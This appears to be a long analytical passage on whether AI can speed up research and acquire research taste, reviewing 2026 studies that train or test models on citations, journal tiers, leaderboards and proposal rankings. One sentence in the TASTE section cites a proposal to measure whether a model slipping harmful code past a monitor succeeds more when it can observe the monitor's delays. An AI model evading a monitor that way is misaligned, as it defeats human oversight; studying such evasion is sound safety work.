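Anthropic accepts that the ability to choose problems may matter most, and that today's training methods may never produce it. But it thinks AI research could still accelerate without that ability. Ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind most large language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again.

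Claude is already good at speeding up code that trains a small AI model, an exercise Anthropic repeats with each new model. In April 2026, Anthropic's best model made the code about 52 times faster, whereas a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that this result does not measure how much faster real training would become.

Anthropic puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work. If people concentrated on that and Claude did the rest, each researcher could steer far more work than before. A formula called Amdahl's law gives the overall effect:

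speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

Here s is the share of the work that still goes at the old speed, and k is how many times faster the rest becomes. If direction-setting is 5 per cent of the work and the rest becomes ten times faster, the speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.095), or about 6.9. Even if the rest took no time, the work as a whole would go only 20 times faster.

| Share still at the old speed | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Upper limit |
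|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |

The argument doesn't depend on the exact share, because even the bottom row would be a large change. In a March 2026 survey of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, the median respondent estimated that the newest model let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI. The company suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. It has also found that human code review has become a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law predicts.

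However, direction-setting is hard to separate from the rest of research. Bell Burnell noticed the first pulsar while reading charts, a routine task that would fall within the other 95 per cent. If machines take over such tasks, researchers may notice less, and younger ones may have fewer chances to develop taste.

Anthropic's more optimistic view is that research taste may be one more capability that models lack for a time and then acquire. It compares taste to explaining why a joke is funny and solving linguistic riddles, which models once did badly. It also cites its models' improvement on a test that used 129 moments from real research. The comparison with jokes is weak because most people can tell at once whether an explanation of a joke is right, whereas it may take years to find out whether a research direction was good. Developers therefore have far less to train research taste on.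 Anthropic itself says that more data and computing power might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one.

### When computing power is scarce

The estimate of 6.9 also depends on nothing else holding research up. AI researchers often have to wait for experiments to run. Suppose that choosing directions takes 5 per cent of a project's time, waiting for computers takes 40 per cent, and writing code and analysing results takes 55 per cent. Making the coding and analysis ten times faster would only double the speed of the project, and even cutting their time to zero would make it about 2.2 times as fast.

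When computing power sets the limit, progress depends on how many experiments a company can afford and how much it learns from each:

progress = (computing budget ÷ cost per run) × average value of a run

Staff speed does not appear in this formula, but taste affects it through the average value of a run. Suppose a company has enough computing power for 100 large runs a year. If one run in ten produces an important result, it gets ten such results. A team whose choices succeed three times in ten gets 30 from the same chips, and the first team would need three times as much computing power to match it. *AI 2027* similarly predicted that without better choices of experiment, faster AI research would soon run into sharply diminishing returns, because hardware is limited and experiments take time.

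Anthropic's account partly supports this objection. The company attributes large-scale research progress mostly to tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a team can run and how quickly. It also reports that its employees, working with AI, now have far more ideas than it can pursue. Someone has to choose which ones to pursue, and choosing well becomes more valuable as the number of ideas grows.

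The objection is weaker when experiments are cheap. The team with poorer taste needs about seven more attempts per success than the better team. At $100 an attempt, that adds about $700, and paying it may be easier than finding a better researcher. At $1 million an attempt, it adds about $7 million. AI can help by making runs more efficient, and researchers already test ideas on small models before paying for large ones. But small-scale results can fail to hold at full size, as they did in Anthropic's supervision experiment, so someone still has to judge which results justify an expensive run.

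## Whether past verdicts and results can teach research taste

Researchers rarely write down why one idea looked more promising than another, but there are records of which papers they cite, which articles editors accept or reject, and which methods scored well. A model trained on enough of these records might learn the judgement behind them, much as it might learn when to grant a refund from recordings of a manager's telephone calls.

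Each kind of verdict is only a proxy for the quality of research. A paper may be cited often because it is important or because its topic is fashionable, so a model that predicts citations well may have learned to recognise fashionable topics without acquiring research taste.

### How a pair of papers becomes a training signal

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a model called Scientific Judge to predict which of two papers has more citations, then used it to train a second model to propose ideas. Scientific Judge's training data came from 2.1 million papers posted up to the end of 2024 in a public preprint archive, where researchers can post papers without formal peer review.

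1. A program finds two papers from the same narrow field and about the same date. Suppose that one has 60 citations and the other 20. The pair qualifies, because the difference is at least 8 citations and at least 30 per cent of the larger number. Papers with 100 and 80 citations would not qualify.
2. The judge receives the titles, abstracts and dates, but no author names or citation counts. It writes out some reasoning and picks a paper. It does this eight times.
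3. Each correct pick scores 1 and each wrong pick 0. The training program compares each score with the average of the eight:

adjustment = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

4. If six of the eight picks are correct, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an adjustment of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The program then changes the weights to make the first kind of reasoning more likely and the second kind less likely. If all eight attempts get the same score, the pair teaches the judge nothing.

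Nobody tells the judge why the first paper did better. Tong and colleagues made 720,341 such pairs, 83 per cent of them from physics.

They tested the judge on 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in its training data. The citation gap in these pairs was wider, at least 32 citations and at least half the larger count. The judge compared each pair twice, once in each order, and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. The best judge, built on the open model Qwen3-30B, scored 82.7 per cent, up from 69.7 per cent before training. Scores rose steadily with more data and larger models.

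GPT-5.4, a general model with no special training for the task, scored 81.6 per cent. The judge's lead of 1.1 points is too small to be meaningful on 1,000 pairs. A large model seems able to learn most of what predicts citations from ordinary pretraining. The smallest models' gains are also hard to interpret. One scored 5.3 per cent before training, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it must often have chosen an answer by its position or failed to give a usable one. Some of its rise to 61.9 per cent came from learning to answer consistently.

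In one example, the judge compared two AI papers posted a week apart in July 2025. One described a new algorithm for reinforcement learning, and the other a way to make artificial training examples more varied. The judge correctly picked the algorithm paper as the more cited, on the grounds that optimisation methods stay in use while methods for producing data change quickly. An experienced researcher might give the same reason. It is a good reason to expect more citations, but the more cited paper may not be the one more worth writing.

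### Training a model to propose ideas

The second model, Scientific Thinker, receives the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. A new idea has no past verdict, so the judge supplies one. The Thinker writes eight ideas for each paper, and the judge compares each idea with the other seven. An idea's reward is the share of these comparisons it wins, so an idea that wins five of seven gets 0.71. Tong and colleagues repeated this for 4,000 papers from the first seven months of 2025.

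Three large models tested the Thinker by voting on which of two ideas would earn more citations. The larger version of the Thinker beat the model it had started from on 81.5 per cent of 200 new papers. It still won 73.0 per cent of the time when the judge used in its training had never learned from citations. About three quarters of its margin above 50 per cent therefore came from training with an ordinary model as the judge, and the rest came from the citation data. Citations mattered somewhat more on papers from later in 2025, where the two versions won 83.0 and 70.5 per cent of the time.

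Nobody carried out any of the ideas. Tong and colleagues defend the vote by pointing out that the same three models picked the more cited of two real papers 84.4 per cent of the time. However, a real abstract reports finished work, whereas the Thinker's ideas can include promises of results that nobody has obtained. Its training also rewards whatever wins comparisons, possibly including a confident tone. The Thinker has clearly learned to write ideas that other models prefer, but it is unknown whether those ideas are better.

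### Journal rankings in management research

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to citations as a guide to judgement because they take years to accumulate, depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks, and are not available to a reviewer deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing. Gong and colleagues instead used the standing of the journal that published an article.

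Individual reviewers' verdicts make poor training data because reviewers hardly agree. Across 48 earlier studies, their agreement averaged 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gong and colleagues argue that thousands of these verdicts, made over decades, still sort work fairly consistently into better and worse journals. On this view, a field has a standard that none of its members can fully state, which is what Collins means by collective tacit knowledge.

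One study of management research sorted 19 journals into four tiers, from exceptional to limited. It reduced each article to a short pitch containing its question and theoretical framing, without its methods, results, authors or journal. It then fine-tuned four models on 4,479 pitches to predict only the tier. The test used 120 pitches from articles published after June 2025, 30 from each tier. Eleven frontier models (the most capable general models of March 2026) and two groups of researchers judged the same pitches.

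| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Eleven frontier models, average | 31.1% |
| Best frontier model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| 174 junior researchers, individual average | 31.7% |
| 174 junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| 48 editors and board members, individual average | 36.2% |
| 48 editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Four fine-tuned models | 55.0–59.2% |

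The majority votes leave out tied pitches, which were 31 of the 120 for the editors and board members.

These scores understate what the frontier models know, because much of the gap in the four-tier test came from not knowing where the boundaries between tiers were. The frontier models had written criteria, whereas the fine-tuned models had seen thousands of examples of where the field sets those boundaries. Six of the eleven frontier models never put a pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87 per cent in a single tier. When the task was to say which of two pitches came from the better journal, three frontier models were right 74 to 79 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning still helped on this task, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.0 to 84.3 per cent.

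The human experts had a similar difficulty. They agreed moderately on which pitches were better and hardly at all on the exact tier. They also had to judge the pitches alone, whereas an editor would normally read the methods and results too, and each pitch had only about three expert ratings. A small fine-tuned model evidently predicts journal tier from a pitch better than experts do, but that is a much narrower skill than an editor's.

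Unlike the experts' confidence, the models' confidence helped predict whether they were right. Gong and colleagues repeated the training in seven other social sciences, and across all eight fields, the most confident tenth of the models' predictions were right 94.6 per cent of the time on average. A journal could use the models' confidence to decide which submissions most need careful human review.

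The best model's accuracy over all pitches ranged from 55.0 per cent in public administration to 85.5 per cent in psychology. The psychology figure is surprisingly high, because reviewers in that field presumably disagree as much as reviewers in others. Fine-tuning may have taught the model which topics and theories go with which journals. Gong and colleagues think surface cues cannot explain their results, because models that had not been fine-tuned scored near chance although they had probably read about journal prestige. But those scores do not rule out surface cues learned during fine-tuning.

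A test with shortened pitches gives some idea of how much wording mattered. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55.0 to 49.2 per cent, while a much smaller model's fell from 57.5 to 33.3 per cent. The smaller model had apparently learned a lot about how the full pitches were written.

### Ideas with measured results

Citations and journal tiers both record opinions. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) instead uses measured results from public leaderboards, which list the scores of competing methods on a standard test. Each example gives a goal and two methods, and a model has to pick the one that scored higher. In one example, the goal was to detect cyber threats in heavy network traffic with few false alarms, and the two methods were an older statistical method and a neural network.

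A language model described each method using the original paper, leaving out results, names and years. People then checked the descriptions used for testing and corrected or removed about 12 per cent of them. This produced 11,488 pairs, of which 869 were for testing. As in the citation test, a pair counted as correct only if the model answered correctly in both orders.

Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a single chip, scored 20 to 25 per cent before fine-tuning, no better than chance, and 77.1 per cent afterwards. GPT-5, a general model from 2025, scored 61.1 per cent. The fine-tuned model scored 70.9 per cent on the pairs with the closest results and about 85 per cent on the rest.

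The lead almost disappeared on newer papers from other fields. Mule and colleagues collected 705 pairs from papers from 2024 onwards, in areas such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction. The same fine-tuned model scored 45.7 per cent on these pairs, and GPT-5 scored 46.0 per cent. The best variant, which had learned to give reasons, scored 49.1 per cent. These pairs were probably also harder, since they had no minimum difference in score. The best variant scored 67.5 per cent on a further 1,750 pairs that other researchers had assembled, but the only outside system tested for comparison was the older GPT-4.1 with a search tool, which scored 51.4 per cent.

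The likely reason is that the main test drew on the same leaderboards and years as the training data. A model could learn which families of method tend to score best on a given kind of benchmark, then apply this to methods it had not seen. Experienced researchers also use this kind of knowledge to choose between methods, but it is less useful when a field changes or a question is new, which is when taste matters most.

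### With and without stated reasons

If taste is tacit, a model that must explain itself might judge worse than one that simply answers. The evidence for this is mixed. In the management study, a model that Gong and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing before choosing a tier scored 40.3 per cent, well below the models that gave only the tier. Mule and colleagues found a smaller difference in their main test, where a model that gave coherent reasons scored 71.4 per cent and one that gave none scored 77.1 per cent, but some of the reasoning models did slightly better in their tests on other data. The citation judge also reasons before every answer, and it performs well.

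The stated reasons may not explain the choice. The variant that did best on other data tended to shorten its reasoning to remarks such as "this idea is more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Claude's explanations of how it had recognised Kelsey Piper's prose were similarly unreliable.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, offer a way to estimate how much of a community's preference stated criteria miss. They collected 42 kinds of real verdict on texts, including jokes, short stories, software and academic papers. For each kind, they compared three ways to predict which texts people would prefer:

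1. **Automatic checks.** Programs measure things such as whether code passes its tests.
2. **Automatic checks and written criteria.** A language model also scores each text on criteria such as whether a paper compares its method with suitable alternatives.
3. **A full model.** Spangher and colleagues fine-tune a model directly on the texts and verdicts, so it can use patterns that nobody has described.

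They score each predictor by how often it ranks a preferred text above one that people passed over. Guessing gives 0.5. The share of predictable preference that the criteria capture is then:

share = (score with criteria − 0.5) ÷ (score of full model − 0.5)

In predicting readers' votes on short stories, the criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Measured above a baseline of 0.5, the criteria captured 57 per cent of what the full model could predict (0.165 ÷ 0.292). For academic papers, the share was 64 per cent for prizes, 61 per cent for acceptance and 58 per cent for citations.

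An obvious objection is that nobody had thought of the right criteria. Spangher and colleagues had several programs propose criteria in repeated rounds, and used a method from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If the latest round improved the score by G, and a share μ of its proposals were new, they estimate that the value still to be found is at most:

remaining value = G × μ ÷ (1 − μ)

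For example, if a round adds 0.004 to the score and one in five proposed criteria is new, further rounds should add no more than 0.001. This assumes that the most useful criteria tend to turn up first. For the short stories, going from 8 to 144 criteria raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the estimated ceiling was 0.668. Using a perfect language model to apply the criteria would also have made little difference.

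When the full model and the criteria pointed to different papers as the most cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often. A laboratory that gave its AI system a written checklist for choosing projects would lose the part of the community's preference that the criteria don't capture.

Spangher and colleagues avoid calling the gap tacit knowledge. No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, and expert criteria might close some of the gap. The share is also measured relative to what a particular trained model can predict, so it leaves out preferences that the model cannot learn. Two people who looked at texts with large gaps named clear writing, surprise and novelty, but often struggled to describe these qualities further. The gap also tended to be wider where more people took part in a verdict, as one would expect from Collins's account of collective knowledge.

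### One researcher's taste

A community's average preference may not help a particular researcher, because good researchers want different things. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to learn the preferences of seven quantum algorithms researchers, using 15 comparisons from each.

Their system scores every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and importance. It then predicts a choice between proposals A and B from the weighted differences:

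preference for A = Σ weight × (A's score − B's score) + adjustments from special rules

Suppose A is one point ahead on novelty and B is 1.5 points ahead on generality. If both weights are 1, A's weighted lead over B is −0.5 and the system predicts B. For a researcher who gives novelty a weight of 2, the lead is +0.5 and the system predicts A. The special rules cover preferences that depend on circumstances, which fixed weights cannot express.

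Fifteen choices are too few to learn all this from scratch, so the system starts from a general pattern of preferences, which it learns by a method Fan and colleagues call privileged hindsight distillation. One model judges past proposals using only what people knew at the time. A second model, which has access to later evidence, reviews the first model's mistakes and rewrites its scoring guide and rules. For instance, if later evidence showed that a proposal's claim to novelty was unfounded, the new guide might require better support for such claims. A screening step removes any revision that reveals an outcome, and the system keeps a revision only if it improves predictions on other proposals. The model's weights never change, so everything it learns this way is explicit in the text of the guide and rules.

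Hindsight seemed to help. With a smaller model, agreement with the reference verdicts was 0.667 when the second model could see later evidence and 0.533 when it could not. But a panel of AI models supplied the reference verdicts, so this does not show that the general pattern matches human judgement.

On ten further choices from each individual researcher, 70 in all, the full system scored 0.693 and the general pattern alone scored 0.680, with confident choices counted more heavily. The difference amounts to about one choice. A method that put the 15 comparisons in GPT-5.5's context window and asked it to predict the rest scored 0.479. Nearly all of the full system's advantage over that method came from the general pattern, so these results are little evidence that the system learned individual taste.

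Such taste does exist, since two of the seven researchers made opposite choices between the same proposals. In a separate trial, 20 researchers from several fields used the system to browse proposals. Excluding ties, they showed more interest in the system's choice than in a simpler method's 68 per cent of the time. That result is useful for a search tool, but it doesn't show whether the researchers were right about the proposals.

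### Whether the answers had leaked

Leakage is a serious problem for any test of research taste that uses past papers. The models' pretraining may include articles that cite or praise the winners, so a model could choose them without foresight. The studies also took different precautions against other shortcuts to the right answer.

| Study | Against leakage | Against other shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
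| Tong and colleagues | Papers posted after the release of the base models | Pairs linked to the same researcher; pairs on closely similar topics |
| Gong and colleagues | Articles published after June 2025 | Names, journals, methods and results removed; shortened pitches |
| Mule and colleagues | A second test with papers from 2024 onwards | Names, years and results removed; checks for length, date and wording |
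| Spangher and colleagues | Comparison of texts from before and after the base model's training | Adjustment for dozens of variables, including topic, venue and year |
| Fan and colleagues | Later evidence withheld from the judging model, but no control over pretraining | The same six criteria for every researcher |

Tong and colleagues have the most convincing check. On 194 pairs of papers posted between September and December 2025, after their two main base models had come out, training raised the larger judge's score from 69.6 to 81.4 per cent. The base model could not have read about these papers. Training may still have given the judge some information from that period, because the citation counts it used seem to date from December 2025 and would partly reflect what researchers were citing that autumn. But this would reveal which topics were popular, not anything about the individual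 papers.

Gong and colleagues cannot rule out that some models had seen the articles, since AI companies do not publish their full training data. But such leakage seems unlikely to explain their main result, because it should have helped the frontier models too, and those did badly.

Memorisation is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the leaderboard study. Mule and colleagues' main test uses older papers whose results may well have been in Qwen3's pretraining data, and fine-tuning might have trained the model to use those memorised results. The second test does not rule this out either, because its papers go back to 2024 and Qwen3 came out in 2025. GPT-5 was probably trained on much of the same literature and did worse, which suggests that memorisation was not enough by itself.

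### Fashion, fame and convention

Famous authors attract citations whatever they write. Removing their names only partly solves this, because Desai and colleagues found that a recent model could often name an author from a title and abstract. Tong and colleagues therefore tested the judges on 541 pairs of papers linked to the same computer scientist and from the same field and quarter, and on another 245 pairs with very similar topics. Training still improved both main judges by 8 to 12 points in each test, so fame and broad topic cannot explain most of what they learned. However, the papers in a pair may still have had different co-authors, and one may have benefited from a fashion within its topic.

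Training on citations raised the judge's accuracy in predicting reviewers' scores for conference submissions from 76.8 to 88.5 per cent, although the test compared only the best-rated tenth of submissions with the worst-rated tenth. It also raised the judge's accuracy in predicting how much attention a paper received in the news and on social media, from 78.1 to 86.3 per cent. A paper can earn citations, high review scores and public attention because it is good or because it presents a popular subject clearly, and the judge may have learned to recognise either quality.

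Citation counts also favour papers that are recognised quickly. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as all the citations it can be expected to receive, but training can use only those it has received so far, which for a paper from 2024 meant at most two years' worth. They acknowledge that some important papers are slow to gain citations. A judge trained on early reactions to Shechtman's crystals would have learned to rate the work poorly, because other scientists were hostile to it.

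Journal standards change as well. Gong and colleagues trained a model on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on the pitches from 2025. It scored 46.7 per cent, compared with 58.3 per cent for the same model trained on recent articles, and it called far too many pitches exceptional. Its score was still well above chance, so something in the older verdicts still applied. But such a model partly learns the conventions of a period, so a developer would have to keep retraining it.

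What a model learns also depends on whose verdicts it is trained on. Spangher and colleagues found that the criteria that best predict citations agree only weakly with those that best predict prizes. A developer who trains a model on one of these records is therefore choosing, perhaps without noticing, which kind of success counts as good research.

### Ideas that nobody tried

These records leave out most of the ideas that researchers consider. In the management study, even a pitch in the lowest tier came from an article that some journal had accepted. The leaderboards have publication bias because they list only methods that somebody thought worth reporting. The preprint archive and the conference data used by Tong and colleagues and by Spangher and colleagues are less selective because they include work that reviewers rejected, but somebody had still finished that work and written it up.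 Fan and colleagues' proposals are also reconstructions of research that people went on to do.

A researcher makes most of her choices before there is a paper to judge. She may think of 20 ideas in a month, drop 15 within minutes and try two. No verdict exists on the other 18. A model trained on finished papers may learn to tell a good paper from a poor one without learning to recognise a bad idea within minutes. Its training data also contains no examples of good ideas that everyone dropped, which is where better taste would be most valuable.

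The tests also leave out close decisions. Tong and colleagues kept only pairs with a large difference in citations, which is sensible because small differences are mostly chance. But a laboratory often has to choose between two plausible projects, which is harder, and an accuracy of 80 per cent on clear cases is weak evidence of how often the judge would choose well between them.

Researchers can fill these gaps only by trying ideas that would otherwise have no result, not with more papers. Tong and colleagues suggest that researchers could carry out some of the Thinker's proposals. They would learn more by also carrying out some that the judge ranked low, since only that would show which good ideas it rejects.

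## How well current models judge and choose research

A researcher who asks an AI system which experiment to run next usually uses a general model, not one fine-tuned on citations or journal decisions. Several groups tested the judgement of general models in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. Most models did no better than guessing at choosing between research proposals, but agents built on similar models beat experienced researchers on some whole projects.

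### Choosing between proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The proposals were in AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. One proposal was to measure whether a model that tries to slip harmful code past a monitor does better if it can observe things such as the monitor's delays. Baig and colleagues built the test in four steps.

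1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions of the kind that might prompt a research project.
2. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. Four people scored each proposal.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

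To estimate how well a person would do, they compared these preferences with the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. The two agreed 77 per cent of the time. This estimate is slightly artificial, because it often compares one person's score for the first proposal with another's for the second. When the same outside researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent, but there were only 50 such pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time.

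With only 92 pairs, luck could easily move this score by several points. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the score and n is the number of pairs, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 92), or 0.10. Fable 5's true accuracy could plausibly be between 50 and 70 per cent. The human estimate of 77 per cent is above that range, and although it has its own margin of about 9 points, a gap of 17 points would still be unlikely to arise by chance. Guessing would score 50 per cent, which is at the bottom of Fable 5's range, so the test barely distinguishes the best model from guessing.

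Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, there would have been a roughly even chance of at least one scoring as high. But Fable 5's score rose when it reasoned more, from 48 per cent at the low setting to 60 per cent at the highest, and it rose by the same 12 points between those settings when the model had to score each proposal separately. That pattern is harder to explain by luck, although both versions used the same pairs. The other 18 models scored within the range expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the best models at other kinds of agent work.

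The human figure also needs qualifying, because the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before their discussions. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when they had discussed the proposals and were strongly confident, and it then reached 68 per cent. It was higher still where the scores were far apart. The models therefore did worse than researchers who had discussed the proposals and felt sure about them, but a researcher judging alone might do no better than Fable 5. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists form such judgements by talking, so they would expect discussion to matter here, but some of these discussions only corrected a misreading.

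Baig and colleagues attributed part of the models' poor performance to two biases. Swapping the order of the proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure and the overall one come from the same runs, it got only about four of the 18 pairs from the same question right. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. A developer could probably correct such a specific error, but 18 pairs are too few to show how much that would help.

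Showing examples of researchers' preferences helped some models and not others. In their explanations, models that had seen examples often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A person who learned taste by watching an adviser would presumably pick up more than such rules.

### Recognising a flawed design

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when a proposal, however interesting, has a design that could never settle its question. It used 1,099 proposals taken from papers submitted between 2022 and 2026 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each proposal contained the paper's hypothesis and experimental plan but not its results. Reviewers had given 641 of the papers high marks for soundness and 458 low. Ho and colleagues left out papers with middling marks and those on which reviewers disagreed.

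Twelve models, all from early 2026 or before, approved an average of 74.0 per cent of the low-scoring proposals. When instructed to reject anything that was not clearly strong, they approved only 19.9 per cent of them, but also rejected most of the good proposals.

| | Usual instructions: flawed proposals rejected | Usual instructions: sound proposals accepted | Strict instructions: flawed proposals rejected | Strict instructions: sound proposals accepted |
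|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 26.0% | 91.8% | 80.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0% | 96.1% | 89.1% | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2% | 97.2% | 72.2% | 66.4% |

If flawed and sound proposals count equally, the average model was right about 59 per cent of the time with the usual instructions and 58 per cent with the strict ones. The strict instructions made models approve fewer proposals but didn't make them better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones. Opus 4.6 was an exception, improving from about 63 to 69 per cent. GPT-5.4, the best model with the usual instructions, rejected every proposal with the strict ones, so its verdicts no longer separated sound proposals from flawed ones.

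A laboratory that relied on such a model would waste a lot of money. Suppose it has 100 proposals, half of them flawed. With the usual instructions, the average model would approve 46 sound proposals and 37 flawed ones, so 45 per cent of the approved projects would be flawed, compared with 50 per cent if the laboratory picked at random. With the strict instructions, about 36 per cent of the approved projects would be flawed, but the laboratory would also reject 32 of its 50 sound proposals.

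The reviewers had read the full papers, so some of their low marks may reflect disappointing results the models could not see. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the same text the models received. Models still approved 64.8 per cent of the proposals these experts thought unsound. Only one expert judged each proposal, so the study doesn't measure how often two experts would agree and has no human score to compare with the models' scores.

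### Choosing the next step

Once a project has produced results, researchers also have to choose what to do next. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave eight models the goals and results of 19 machine-learning papers. For each paper, the models chose between a next step that its own authors had recommended and one from a similar paper. One project had trained AI agents to search biomedical papers. Its authors wanted to give the agents tools that scientists use, such as tools for following citations, while the alternative was to let human experts approve or redirect the agents' decisions.

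Each model saw the 80 pairs in both orders. The models chose the authors' direction both times in 45.0 to 67.5 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 25 per cent. In a pilot, ten people chose the authors' direction in 61.1 per cent of their answers, but each person saw a pair only once, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

A rough comparison between the models and the people counts a model as half right when its answer changed with the order of the pair. On the ranges that Trehan and Chopra report, the weakest model would then score between 54 and 59 per cent and the best between 74 and 76 per cent. The people answered only 23 of the pairs, so the comparison is unreliable, but it gives no sign that they were better than the models.

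Agreement with the authors is weak evidence of taste, though. A program that always picked the option whose wording was closer to the paper's would have agreed with them on 80 per cent of pairs, more often than any of the models did. Trehan and Chopra do not treat the authors' choices as correct, and are more interested in the models' consistent disagreements. On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models chose the alternative in both orders, often favouring tests of a result at larger scale or in more settings. If many laboratories took advice from such models, their research might drift in the same direction.

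### Proposing research

A model that is bad at ranking other people's proposals might still write good ones. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the literature of four research fields up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. It then compared the proposals with the papers that researchers in the same fields published between January and August 2026.

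The comparison splits each idea into five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. An AI judge decides whether two documents match on each part, and rarer matches count for more:

weight = −log₂(share of human papers with a match on that part among similar human papers)

If half of the human papers have a match for their problem and one in 16 has a match for its research plan, the problem gets a weight of 1 and the plan a weight of 4. Zhong and colleagues define the human level as the degree to which the 2026 papers match one another. This level is itself low. In machine-learning systems, it is 13.6 per cent of the weighted parts. On average, the agents reached about 18 per cent of the human level for ideas and 26 per cent for the literature they cited.

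The agents matched researchers much more often on problems and motivations than on approaches and plans. Giving them a map of the field, letting them read one another's proposals, and having them write up to 17 times as many each made little difference.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether AI proposals that resemble nothing published in 2026 could be good ideas that everybody missed. Experts rated AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals were rated furthest behind the human papers on their chance of success, and those that matched no human paper did worst. Publication bias favours the human papers in this comparison.

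Researchers who published early in 2026 had probably begun their experiments in 2025, so they already knew things about their approaches that the agents could not have read. The agents' low match on approaches and plans may therefore reflect missing information as much as poor taste. One would expect this result if the literature records a field's open problems fairly well, while knowledge of what is likely to work stays in laboratories until somebody publishes it. Some of the agents also ran on small, cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and larger models might match better.

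### Predictions tested by experiment

Judgements about proposals are easier to assess when somebody runs the experiments. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had AI agents propose experiments and then ran all of them.

1. An agent reads one of seven recent papers on language processing, along with its code, and proposes five small experiments.
2. For each experiment, it sets a threshold in advance, such as a difference of at least 5 percentage points, and states the probability that the result will pass it. It also ranks the five experiments by how worthwhile they are.
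3. A different agent carries out every experiment, including the lowest ranked, without seeing the predictions or the ranking.
4. Kanke's software reruns the evaluation on a new machine and records whether the result passed the threshold. Three AI models then judge how sound and valuable each experiment was.

Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, produced 415 experiments this way. Running all of them supplies data that published papers leave out, an omission that limits training on those papers.

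Kanke measured the predictions with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Each prediction is scored by the squared difference between it and the outcome, which is 1 if the result passes the threshold and 0 if not. A prediction of 80 per cent therefore scores 0.04 if the result passes and 0.64 if it fails, so lower scores are better. The agents averaged 0.192. A method that always predicted the pass rate from the other papers scored 0.240, so the agents had some foresight. But a fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five written plans, predicted the results about as well, with a difference of 0.006, well within the margin of error.

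The agent had read the code, searched the literature and designed the experiments. A person who had done all that would probably have picked up some tacit knowledge, such as doubts and hunches that were not in the written plan. The agent seems to have gained no useful expectation beyond what it wrote down. However, Kanke points out that this may be partly because each plan had to be complete enough for another agent to carry out.

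The agents' rankings were not much use either. An agent's first choice was also the AI judges' favourite 38 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick. But the experiment the agent had written down first was the judges' favourite about as often, and it was also the agent's first choice in 47 per cent of cases. Agents tended to write down the most obvious experiment first. They also tended to give high ranks to experiments that were likely to pass, which is sensible for someone who wants a clear answer but means running many experiments with predictable results.

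The proposals were better than the rankings. The judges rated 194 of the 415 as sound, valuable and new. Of those, 73 also went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would have thought of. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of all the experiments that went beyond the paper in this way, so models differ in the kind of research they favour. Only 5 per cent of the experiments opened a new direction. AI models gave all these ratings, and no researchers ranked the same experiments, so it is unknown whether a person would have chosen better.

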